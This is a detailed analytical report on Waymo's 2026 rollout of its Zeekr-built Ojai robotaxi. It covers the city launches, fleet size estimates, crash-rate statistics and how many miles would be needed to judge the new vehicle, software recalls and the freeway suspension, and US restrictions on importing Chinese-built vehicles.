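Waymo responds to its critics mainly by citing safety. Its spokesperson reminded Westword that Uber and Lyft have faced controversy over drivers who sexually assaulted passengers. A car without a driver removes that danger. The subject is sensitive in Colorado, where state representative Jenny Willford sponsored a rideshare safety bill after, by her account, a Lyft driver victimized her. Waymo has said less about jobs. The Colorado Sun reported in July that the company wasn't hiring in Denver and wouldn't say how many people it employed there.

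Governor Jared Polis supports the company and said in Waymo's launch announcement that the service "helps us achieve cleaner air sooner". That depends on which trips the vans replace. An Ojai pollutes less than a gasoline car on the same trip, but replacing a bus or bicycle ride doesn't make the air cleaner, and the vans also drive empty between passengers. Polis can't run for another term and leaves office in January 2027. His successor and the legislature could add the oversight that the 2017 law left out.

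In August, the Colorado Polling Institute asked voters who had never ridden in a self-driving taxi whether they would try one. Fifty-eight percent said they were unlikely to and 32 percent said they were likely to. Early problems may have added to their doubts. That month, a Waymo vehicle got stuck among cones and lane closures on Colfax Avenue, one of the city's main streets. But public reluctance is unlikely to limit the service soon, because the tens of thousands of people on a waitlist are more than enough to keep a few dozen vans busy.

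### Las Vegas

In November 2025, Waymo announced that it would begin service in Las Vegas "next summer" (Waymo, *From the road*, 2025). It admitted its first public riders there on 14 September 2026, about a week before the end of summer.

News reports overstated how open the service was. KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* reported that Waymo would offer rides "to the general public", and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, used the same phrase. But when Waymo added the airport on 21 October, it gave access only to "current Waymo riders" in the city and said it would gradually welcome more "before opening to everyone". So five weeks after the launch, Las Vegas was at the same stage as Denver. Waymo doesn't seem to have announced a general opening since.

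An invitation list is a particular drawback in Las Vegas because tourists make up much of the demand around the casinos. A tourist in town for three nights can't wait a few weeks for a turn the way a resident can.

The Las Vegas fleet consists mainly of Ojais, though Herger's word "primarily" suggests that some Jaguars may also be in use. He calls it the first such fleet, but Denver and San Diego had opened with the van two weeks earlier. Las Vegas, San Francisco and Los Angeles are due to be the first cities to get the silver version of the Ojai.

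The Las Vegas service area was 24 square miles in October, less than half the size of Denver's. It runs north along the Strip to Sahara Avenue and from the edge of Spring Valley in the west to Winchester in the east. Most of it is in unincorporated Clark County, outside the city of Las Vegas, whose boundary at the Strip is Sahara Avenue. It includes many of the places visitors want to go. Waymo has partnerships with the Venetian Resort and with Allegiant Stadium, where its passengers have their own pickup and drop-off area.

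Harry Reid International Airport has pickup zones for autonomous vehicles at Terminals 1 and 3. Las Vegas got airport rides within six weeks of its first public trips, while Denver's service opened without airport rides or a date for adding them.

In August, the Nevada Transportation Authority, the state regulator, gave the fleet permission to carry passengers. The main objection on record is Kelsey Brickl's petition over wheelchair access.

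### The May plan compared with December

| City | First public rides in the Ojai | Open to everyone | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | June | 19 August | Ojai and I-Pace |
| Los Angeles | June | 19 August | Ojai and I-Pace |
| Phoenix | June | 19 August | Ojai and I-Pace |
| San Diego | 1 September | 14 October | Ojai |
| Denver | 1 September | No opening announced | Ojai |
| Las Vegas | 14 September | No opening announced | Mainly Ojai |

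Waymo named three new cities in May and started public rides in all of them within 16 weeks. In August, AutoTechInsight still listed the launches as planned for "later in 2026", so they came near the early end of the period Waymo had led people to expect.

Waymo kept the second part of the plan in August if "everyone" meant all its customers in the cities that already had the Ojai in May. If it also meant customers in the new cities, Waymo has until 31 December to open Denver and Las Vegas. The company separately told Westword that it would be "fully operational" in Denver before the end of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with an invitation-only service.

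## How much of the Jaguar fleet has the Ojai replaced?

The Ojai has replaced very little of the Jaguar fleet so far, as Waymo has mostly added Ojais while keeping its Jaguars. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. About 3,700 of them were probably Jaguars, based on the August figure in Electrek's *You can now ride a Chinese EV in the US*. That leaves roughly 800 Ojais, or 18 percent of the fleet.

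### Four counts that reports mix up

Waymo doesn't publish the split between the two vehicles, so outsiders have to piece it together from shipping records, recall filings and remarks to reporters. These sources count different things:

- Imported vans have arrived in the United States from China.
- Fitted vans have received the Waymo Driver in Mesa.
- Vans in the commercial fleet carry passengers.
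- Waymo's whole fleet includes the Jaguars, which make up most of it.

The headline on one AutoTechInsight article describes more than 3,200 imported vans as "robo-taxis", though about 300 were carrying passengers at the time.

The first public figure for the commercial fleet is from May, when *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Waymo was starting with around 100 vans. For the whole fleet, the forecasting company FutureSearch compared two recall filings and found 3,871 vehicles in June and 4,488 in November. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) reported on the June filing.

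| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Ojais ready for passengers | About 100 | Los Angeles Times |
| June | Whole fleet | 3,871 | FutureSearch |
| Mid-August | Vans imported since 2024 | More than 3,200 | Carscoops, citing Forbes |
| Mid-August | Vans at Mesa, hundreds of them fitted | Nearly 1,000 | Electrek |
| 19 August | Ojais in the commercial fleet | About 300 | AutoTechInsight |
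| 1 September | Commercial fleet, both models | More than 4,000 | Axios |
| November | Whole fleet | 4,488 | Rivers |

No separate count of Ojais seems to have been published since August, so the figure of 800 comes from subtraction and could be too high or too low. If Waymo has only the 3,500 or so Jaguars it planned for in 2025, there could be nearly 1,000 Ojais. If it has finished more Jaguars since August, there are fewer than 800. A recall can also include vehicles that are still in testing, so some of the Ojais may not be carrying passengers. The August figures are consistent, since 3,700 Jaguars and 300 Ojais add up to 4,000 vehicles.

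### Will Waymo reach 5,000 imports by the end of the year?

The import figures come from bills of lading, which list a ship's cargo. 凤凰网's *关税高达127.5%也划算！谷歌Waymo自动驾驶公司已买3200辆中国汽车* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Forbes findings, names the research company ImportGenius as the source of the data. It also reports that people in the industry had expected Waymo to import at most 1,000 vans because of the tariff.

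MoffettNathanson, a research firm that tracks shipping data, forecast that Waymo would import 5,000 vans by the end of 2026, according to Axios. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) cites an October New York Post report that puts the planned total at 5,100.

Waymo would have to ship vans slightly faster than before to reach either number. More than 2,600 arrived between January and mid-August, or about 350 a month. At that pace, the total would be about 4,800 at the end of December. Waymo would have to import about 390 a month to reach 5,000. The forecast is therefore plausible, but no import count from November or December appears to be public yet to confirm it.

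### Why were so few of the imported vans in service?

In mid-August, around 2,900 of the imported vans were not carrying passengers. Some were at the factory in Mesa, where Electrek counted nearly 1,000 and CleanTechnica put the number at about 500. The counts may come from different days, or one observer may not have been able to see the whole site. Even by the higher count, about 1,900 vans were somewhere else. Waymo hasn't said how many it was using for tests, had in storage or had already sent to cities where it was about to start service.

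Shipping and fitting explain only part of the gap. A van that landed in July could easily still have been waiting for its sensors in August. But about 600 vans had arrived by the end of 2025, twice as many as were in service eight months later. Some of those 600 were early test vehicles that may never carry a paying passenger.

Permits were probably a larger cause. According to a letter from Waymo to the CPUC, the DMV approved the Ojai for driverless service in California on 21 November 2025. The CPUC didn't decide until almost nine months later. Until then, each additional van in San Francisco or Los Angeles would have cost money to run without earning fares, and those two cities have more than half of Waymo's vehicles. The delay doesn't explain why Waymo also kept the number low in Phoenix, where it may have wanted to test a new vehicle on a small group of riders first.

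Waymo may not have needed many more vehicles over the summer either. From July to September, its vehicles drove 18 percent more miles in California than in the previous quarter but gave 3 percent fewer rides, according to an analysis of company filings in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The vehicles had no passenger for nearly 48 percent of those miles, up from 41 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew faster than demand, but also that Waymo was moving cars to prepare new areas and that a pause in freeway service had left cars in the wrong places. Demand recovered in September, which was Waymo's busiest month in the state so far.

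Waymo may also have imported vans before it needed them because Congress might ban Chinese-built vehicles. The company hasn't given this as a reason.

### The factory in Mesa

Waymo runs the factory with Magna, the parent company of the Austrian firm that built the I-Pace. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* describes a 239,000-square-foot plant with hundreds of workers. Waymo opened it to finish the last Jaguars and designed it so it could also fit the sixth-generation system to other vehicles.

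After workers install the sensors and computer, the vehicle must pass checks that Waymo calls validation and commissioning before it can carry passengers. Waymo says it has made this stage much faster and cheaper. A car for the Phoenix service can drive itself out of the building and pick up its first passenger less than 30 minutes later. Cars for other cities travel to a local depot and can enter service within hours of arriving.

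Waymo gave those times in May 2025, when the factory was finishing Jaguars, and it hasn't published separate ones for the Ojai. If the Ojai's times are similar, the checks at the end of the line can't explain why thousands of vans waited for months.

The most quoted figure for the factory, "tens of thousands" of vehicles a year, is what Waymo said it could produce "when the facility is operating at full capacity". Waymo also said it would add an automated assembly line over time. In May 2026, Electrek still described the factory as "scaling toward" that capacity. The figure therefore doesn't show how many vehicles the factory produces now.

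Waymo doesn't publish the actual rate, but its fleet figures allow a rough estimate. The company had a little over 1,500 Jaguars in service in May 2025 and about 3,700 in August 2026, an increase of about 2,200 in 15 months. The factory also fitted several hundred Ojais in that time, which brings the total to about 200 vehicles a month, or 2,400 a year. Even the low end of "tens of thousands" a year, 20,000, is about eight times as many.

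Growth has since slowed. Between the June and November recalls, the whole fleet grew by 617 vehicles, about 115 a month. The factory may have fitted out more vehicles than that, since some finished vans could be waiting for a city to open, and Waymo may have retired a few damaged Jaguars.

This makes the company's reported goal of 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 look out of reach. Waymo would have to add about 3,500 vehicles in December, roughly 30 times its recent monthly growth. The goal would make more sense as a count of the vehicles Waymo owns. With 3,700 Jaguars and 5,000 imported vans, it would have 8,700 at the end of the year, though thousands would not be carrying passengers. To reach the next goal of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, Waymo would have to add nearly 1,200 a month from December on.

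### Is "replacement" the right word?

The Ojai has replaced the Jaguar among the vehicles Waymo buys, but not yet among those on the streets. The Los Angeles Times wrote in May that the vans would "supplement" the Jaguars, which describes what has happened since better than "replace" does.

There is little sign yet that Waymo is retiring its Jaguars, although Electrek describes it as "phasing out" the cars. The same article reports that Waymo will eventually let passengers choose between an Ojai and an I-Pace, which suggests the I-Pace will not leave service soon. Waymo does not appear to have announced a retirement date for the I-Pace or said how many it has retired.

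Waymo was still launching in new cities with Jaguars in September. According to Axios, Tampa started with I-Paces on the same day that Denver and San Diego became the first cities to have only Ojais. Waymo had suggested that Tampa would get the Ojai too, but it didn't at launch.

Most of Waymo's other cities also depend on the older car. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg list of fleet sizes on 1 September. Austin had more than 300 vehicles, Atlanta and Miami more than 200 each, and Nashville and Dallas around 100 each. Together with Orlando and Houston, these cities had at least 1,000 vehicles, and Waymo had not announced public Ojai rides in any of them. Denver and San Diego, the cities with only Ojais, had some of the smallest fleets, with dozens of vehicles each.

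The Jaguars could keep running for years, since George reported that they had hundreds of thousands of miles left in January 2026. The California filings show that Waymo's vehicles drove 33.3 million miles in the state in three months, and Bloomberg lists at least 2,100 vehicles in San Francisco and Los Angeles. That works out to about 170 miles per vehicle per day. At this rate, a Jaguar with 200,000 miles left in January would last until early 2029, and one with 300,000 until late 2030. The oldest cars presumably have less time.

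Waymo has a financial reason to keep the Jaguars running, because it has already paid for them and their equipment, and it has to equip another van for each one it retires early. But running two generations of the system means testing software on both and stocking spare parts for both, including parts for a car no longer in production. If repairs become expensive, Waymo could retire the Jaguars well before they reach their mileage limit.

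#### One depot in San Francisco

Observations at a single San Francisco depot suggest that the Ojai is catching up with the Jaguar. In *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, Herger (2026) counted about 102 Ojais and 98 Jaguars at around 2:30 on a Wednesday afternoon, and wrote that it was the first time the Ojais had been in the majority. On an earlier visit, described in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco on August 21st, 2026*, about half of the vehicles appeared to be Ojais.

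This is one person's count at one depot, so it doesn't mean that half of San Francisco's robotaxis are Ojais. The 200 vehicles he saw were about a sixth of the city's fleet, and a depot count leaves out cars that are out serving passengers. If Waymo was sending Jaguars out more often, or was preparing newly delivered vans for service, Ojais would make up a larger share of the parked vehicles than of the fleet. The count does show that the van had become common in San Francisco by October, which fits with Waymo using most of its Ojais in only a few cities.

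### When could Ojais outnumber Jaguars?

The date when Waymo has as many Ojais as Jaguars depends mainly on how fast it puts the vans into service. Starting from 800 Ojais and 3,700 Jaguars at the end of November 2026, it needs 2,900 more vans to match the number of Jaguars.

The table's lower rate, 150 Ojais a month, is roughly how fast the fleet seems to have grown since August. The higher rate, 350 a month, is how fast vans arrived from China in the first seven months of the year, so it assumes that the factory and depots can put vans into service as fast as they arrive. The last column also assumes that Waymo retires 50 Jaguars a month.

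| Ojais entering service | No Jaguars retired | 50 Jaguars retired a month |
|---|---|---|
| 150 a month | July 2028 | February 2028 |
| 350 a month | August 2027 | July 2027 |

If the Mesa factory built 20,000 vans a year, Ojais would outnumber Jaguars in less than two months, but there is no evidence in the fleet figures that it is close to that rate.

Waymo probably already has enough vans in the country. If imports continued at 350 a month after mid-August, the total passed 3,700 in late September and reached about 4,500 by early December. Some of those are test vehicles, but the supply of vans is now a smaller obstacle than fitting them out and finding work for them. Depot space shouldn't be a serious problem, since Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that the van is only 1 percent larger than the Jaguar.

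### The Hyundai Ioniq 5

The Jaguar's eventual replacement may be the Hyundai Ioniq 5, the other vehicle for Waymo's sixth-generation system, rather than the Ojai. The Ioniq 5 is an electric crossover that Hyundai also sells to ordinary drivers, which makes it more like the I-Pace than the Ojai. It has hinged doors, and Waymo has to work with a cabin designed for families.

S&P Global's figure of 50,000 Ioniq 5s by 2028 is ten times the number of Zeekr vans expected by the end of 2026. If Hyundai delivers close to that many, the Jaguar and the Ojai will each make up a minority of Waymo's fleet. George describes the company's plans less specifically, saying that Hyundais and Zeekrs together will outnumber Jaguars over time.

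The Hyundai is well behind the Ojai in testing. On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced that its "growing fleet" of Ioniq 5s had begun driving autonomously with a specialist on board. In this phase, Waymo checks that the system works in the new car before taking the specialist out. The check is necessary because the sensors sit at different heights and angles, and the car brakes and steers differently.

On 1 September, Axios still described the Hyundai Ioniq 5 as in testing, and in late October Herger wrote that people had spotted very few. Waymo does not appear to have announced driverless trips in the car since then, even for its employees.

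Waymo took about four months to go from driverless Ojai rides for employees in February to the first public rides in June. If the Hyundai took as long and reached the employee stage in December, the public could first ride in it in April 2027. The Hyundai could move faster because the sixth-generation system is already in public service in the Ojai. But California regulators had to approve the Ojai separately, and the Hyundai would probably need similar permission before Waymo could use it in its two largest markets.

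## Does the Jaguar's safety record carry over to the Ojai?

It is too early to tell. Waymo's vehicles have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the same areas, but Jaguars drove almost all of the miles in that record. By early December 2026, the Ojais had probably driven about 10 million miles. If they have had no serious crash, they need only a few million more miles to show that they have fewer such crashes than people do. Showing that they match the Jaguars would take years at the fleet's present size.

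### Waymo's crash record

In June 2026, Waymo published an analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles through the end of March in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. An update on 24 September added the miles from April to June, and the results were very similar.

| Compared with human drivers | To March 2026 | To June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 220.6 million | 271.3 million |
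| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 94% fewer | 95% fewer |
| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

Waymo also gives the September result for serious crashes as "55 fewer". Together with the percentage, this implies that its vehicles had three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The June figures also imply three, so the vehicles seem to have driven another 50 million miles without another serious crash. Three is a small number, and chance could have made it lower or higher, but the 95 percent confidence range for the reduction is still about 85 to 99 percent if the human figure is treated as exact.

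The real count could be a little higher than three. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication.

The vehicles had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 against an expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include cases where a person drove into the back of a robotaxi.

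### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimates of total miles driven, both from state records for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crash rates vary within a county, so it gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most.

The crash rate for human drivers counts every vehicle in a crash. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. Waymo's rate is comparable to the per-driver figure, because the other car in a crash usually belongs to someone else. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by total miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

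Many minor crashes involving human drivers never reach the police. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human rate to account for a federal estimate that 32 percent go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which if anything favors the human drivers.

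Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticized the comparison, pointing out that the vehicles drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Quartz also makes the comparison sound closer than it is by describing human drivers on "identical routes", since Waymo matches the areas but not the individual trips.

Waymo acknowledges several other limits. Its benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night, and it covers cities with hardly any snow. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. The human figures include drunk drivers and people in old cars, so beating them is a lower standard than beating a sober driver in a new car. Insurance data partly address this last limit. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles and found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for drivers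 overall, and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of recent models.

Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, which leaves fewer people inside who could be hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that deployed an airbag fell by the same 82 percent. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, whom Waymo quotes, says the consistent results across locations strengthen the conclusions.

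This is good evidence about the Jaguar's safety on city streets. The reductions are large, and other researchers can check the crash counts against reports that companies must file with the federal regulator NHTSA.

### How much of the record comes from the Ojai?

The safety record runs through March, two months before Waymo invited the public to ride in the Ojai. It may include a few Ojai miles, because employees had been taking driverless rides in the van since February. The September update also covers June, when the first public passengers rode.

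Even together, these miles are a small part of the total. If 100 Ojais had each driven 1,000 miles a week from mid-February to the end of June, they would have covered 2 million miles, less than 1 percent of the total. The true share is probably smaller, because Waymo didn't have 100 vans ready for passengers until late May. The record is essentially the Jaguar's, though it also includes some early driving by the Chrysler minivans that Waymo retired in 2023.

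Waymo doesn't separate its results by vehicle. It argues that splitting the miles into smaller groups weakens the statistics, and that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology. For example, studies of automatic emergency braking often combine cars from several manufacturers. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out whether a technology works in general, but it can hide one version that works less well than the others.

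### Waymo's case that the record carries over

The main argument of *Same Driver, new vehicle*, Waymo's announcement of the Ojai's public launch, is that the van benefits from what the company learned in the Jaguar. For example, software that has learned to expect a child to run out from behind a parked car doesn't have to learn this again in a van.

Waymo also reviews each new combination of hardware and software before using it without a human driver. It tests the vehicle's equipment, its driving and how the company operates it against set criteria. It then puts the evidence into a "safety case", a formal argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The Jaguar's good crash record indirectly supports this process, because the Jaguar went through the same kind of review first.

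Simulation lets Waymo test dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its system in the place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The accuracy of such a test for the Ojai depends on how well the simulation models the van's sensors, brakes and tires.

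Waymo's crash rates have also stayed low as it has repeatedly updated its software, moved into new cities and added airports, but it made most of those changes with the same car.

### Why the Ojai could be different

The Ojai may use largely the same software as the Jaguar, but it has fewer, redesigned sensors. Even if these sensors are better, the software has to interpret signals that differ from those it received over most of its 271 million miles.

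The van also responds differently to commands than the Jaguar does, so the software has to account for how quickly the Ojai slows when it brakes and how far its taller body leans in a sharp turn. Small errors would matter most in rear-end crashes, where Waymo's advantage over human drivers is already among the smallest of any crash type. The van could hit the car ahead if it brakes too late, or be hit from behind if it brakes harder than necessary.

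When the software can't avoid a crash, how badly someone is injured depends partly on the vehicle's shape and stiffness. A boxy van like the Ojai may strike a pedestrian differently from a Jaguar. The Ojai's body could also prevent some injuries, since a sliding door can't swing open into a cyclist's path.

The Jaguar's 95 percent figure therefore can't simply be applied to the Ojai, which needs its own safety record, though none of this shows that the Ojai is more dangerous.

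### How many miles would settle it?

Waymo reports no serious crashes in the 5.4 million miles its vehicles drove in Atlanta. It estimates that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 in those miles, or 0.22 per million miles.

That was not enough to prove a lower rate of serious crashes. If crashes happen independently at a rate of λ per million miles, the chance of having none in *m* million miles is:

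P(no crash) = e^(−λm)

With 1.2 expected crashes, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 30 percent chance of driving that distance without a serious crash. To be 95 percent confident that the fleet's crash rate is lower, that chance must fall to 5 percent, which happens when λm is about 3. The vehicles would therefore have to drive far enough that human drivers would be expected to have about three serious crashes, which is 13.5 million miles at the Atlanta rate.

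The time this takes depends on the number of vans. In June, Waymo's vehicles drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 1,000 each. At that rate, the 300 vans in service in August would have needed about 45 weeks to cover 13.5 million miles.

The Ojai fleet is larger now, though perhaps smaller than the earlier estimate of 800, which assumed 3,700 Jaguars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on a recall that Waymo decided on in June, lists 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth-generation system and therefore all Jaguars. If all of them were still among the 4,488 vehicles recalled in November, the other 617 were Ojais.

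Atlanta is also not the best comparison, because Waymo has not announced public Ojai rides there. The table uses the latest human rates for the three cities where the van has been in service longest and includes the original Atlanta figure for reference.

| Human rate used | Serious crashes per million miles | Crash-free miles needed | With 300 vans | With 617 vans | With 800 vans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
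| San Francisco | 0.39 | 7.7 million | 26 weeks | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Atlanta | 0.22 | 13.5 million | 45 weeks | 22 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Los Angeles | 0.15 | 20 million | 67 weeks | 32 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Phoenix | 0.10 | 30 million | 100 weeks | 49 weeks | 38 weeks |

If the vans split their miles equally among San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, they would need about 14 million, close to the Atlanta figure.

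The Ojais have already covered much of that distance. They had driven 9 to 10 million miles by the end of November, assuming that each van drove 1,000 miles a week and that the fleet grew steadily from 100 vans in June to 300 in mid-August and then to between 617 and 800 by the end of November. They would reach 13.5 million miles between late December and late January. A single serious crash would raise the required distance to about 21 million miles.

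This calculation may be too optimistic because it treats crashes as independent. Robotaxis share software, so one fault can affect many of them at once. On 18 May, seven Waymo vehicles drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. None crashed, but the incident shows that failures can cluster, which makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety.

#### Matching the Jaguar

Being safer than human drivers is also a lower standard than being as safe as the Jaguar. The existing record is about one serious crash per 90 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that the Ojai's rate is less than double that, the vans would need to drive about 136 million miles without a serious crash. The present fleet would take roughly three to four years to drive that far, though a growing fleet would take less time.

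Airbag deployments could give an earlier answer because they are more common. Waymo's vehicles have 0.29 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles. If the Ojai has them at the same rate, about 21 million miles would be enough to show that its true rate is less than double that figure. The vans could reach that distance in March or April 2027.

Outsiders may still be unable to calculate the Ojai's crash rate. Companies report the make and model of each vehicle in their federal crash reports, so researchers can count the Ojai's crashes. But a rate also requires mileage, which Waymo publishes by city, not by model. Waymo also takes about three months to publish each quarter's data, so figures through December would probably appear in late March.

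### What went wrong in 2026

Crash rates leave out mistakes that happen not to cause a crash. In late 2025 and 2026, Waymo recalled vehicles several times over such mistakes. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and can change their software remotely, so a recall doesn't mean the cars went back to a workshop.

| Problem | Systems recalled | Vehicles in the known incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Fifth generation | Jaguars |
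| Driving into flooded roads | Fifth and sixth | Almost certainly a Jaguar in the April incident |
| Entering freeway construction zones, April and May | Fifth generation | Jaguars |
| Entering closed freeway lanes, October and November | Fifth and sixth | Not stated |
| Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Fifth and sixth | Not stated |

#### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers fifth-generation software released from 20 August until an update on 5 November. The school bus fault therefore involved the Jaguar, the only Waymo model carrying the public at the time.

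The dates also complicate the argument that the Ojai uses a proven driver. The Waymo Driver changes with each release, and a new release can introduce a fault that didn't exist when the earlier miles were driven. *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways* (Torchinsky, 2026) still lists stopped school buses among the ordinary situations that have confused Waymo's vehicles. It also mentions a Waymo vehicle that struck a child in a school zone, though the child was not seriously hurt.

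#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the city, according to Transport Topics. The vehicle was almost certainly a Jaguar, since only employees in San Francisco and Los Angeles were taking driverless rides in the Ojai at the time.

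The recall covered both vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems and estimates that 100 percent of them have the defect. Sharing software can therefore pass on faults as well as experience. The Ojai's new sensors didn't exempt it from the recall, because the fault was in how the system responded to water it had detected.

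Waymo first responded by keeping its vehicles off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, while it worked on a permanent fix. In May it paused service in five cities after a software patch failed to keep vehicles out of standing water, The Next Web reported.

#### Construction zones in the spring

The first freeway recall followed 13 incidents. On 11 and 19 April, six vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, the seven Bay Area vehicles drove between cones marking a closed lane. According to the recall report, the system had failed to recognize the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

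One passenger wrote on X that his car "blasted through cones" and "sped away from the cops" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). He said he had felt "utterly helpless".

Waymo stopped its freeway service and updated the software. The new version was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the vehicle might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the wider return on 29 July.

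This recall included only the fifth-generation system because Waymo limited it to vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver, which the Ojai could not yet do. The Ojai's exclusion is therefore not evidence that it handled construction better.

### The freeway suspension

The summer update didn't solve the problem. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo vehicles entered closed freeway lanes eight more times, Rivers reports. On 9 November, three drove into an active construction zone on U.S. 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo said the 11 closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

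On 11 November, the California DMV banned Waymo from driving on the state's freeways without a human driver. It called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that they had continued despite the changes made after May. The order became public on 17 November.

The California DMV has authority only in California, so the headline of Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) gets the scope wrong. Waymo chose to extend the pause to the rest of the country. The pause affected fewer places than "nationwide" suggests, because Waymo offered freeway trips only in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

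Waymo issued two recalls in November, days after California banned robotaxis from freeways. Sinkewicz (2026) reported them on 21 November in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other vehicles that stopped for a police officer's hand signal but then moved off too soon. Each recall covers all 4,488 vehicles, including the Ojais.

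The reports don't identify the vehicle models in the November incidents. Most of Waymo's vehicles are Jaguars, so most of the incidents probably involved Jaguars, but the recall also covers the sixth-generation system. This evidence doesn't justify blaming the Ojai for the failures or assuming that its new sensors prevent them.

The incidents also point to a gap in the Jaguar's own record. Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles, so the 95 percent figure is little help in judging how safe either vehicle is on a freeway. Freeways can be more dangerous when a car can't handle a situation, because stopping in a lane can cause a serious crash, while a car on a city street can usually stop without much danger. Torchinsky had expected highways to be easier than city streets because they have no pedestrians or complicated intersections.

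Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem before it filed the recall, according to Rivers. The freeway problem still had no final fix on 30 November, so Waymo was keeping its vehicles off freeways. The DMV's restriction stays in place until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action, and there is no announced date for a return. Rides on surface streets continue. Waymo can also keep testing on freeways with trained specialists on board, as EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports.

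## Can Waymo go on importing a vehicle built in China?

Waymo can import the Ojai for now. A US Commerce Department rule restricts Chinese technology in vehicles that exchange data by radio, and Waymo says the Ojai complies because Zeekr ships the van without communications equipment or self-driving software. A bill in Congress, the Connected Vehicle Security Act, would undercut that argument by also banning vehicles because they come from China. The House may vote on the bill in the week of 7 December 2026, and the vehicle ban would start on 1 January 2027. If the bill becomes law in the form reported in early December, Waymo will probably need a waiver to import more Ojais.

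### What the Connected Vehicle Rule bans

The Commerce Department issued the Connected Vehicle Rule in January 2025. *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill* (Peters, Fischer and Reinstein, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, says the rule covers passenger vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds and technology linked to China or Russia. The rule is aimed at automated driving systems and equipment that communicates by radio at frequencies above 450 megahertz. Cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth use frequencies above that limit, while most remote keys and tire-pressure sensors use lower ones.

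The rule took effect on 17 March 2025, but its bans start in stages:

- **Software:** From model year 2027, companies may not import or sell connected vehicles whose communications or self-driving software comes from suppliers under Chinese or Russian control.
- **Hardware:** From model year 2030, in general, the ban extends to communications hardware such as cellular modems.
- **Manufacturers:** A carmaker under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected vehicles in the United States, or use self-driving ones to offer commercial services there.

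The limits on manufacturers are separate from the technology bans. Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the limits as applying to any company "owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" either country. Zeekr therefore could not start its own robotaxi service in Phoenix, even with American software.

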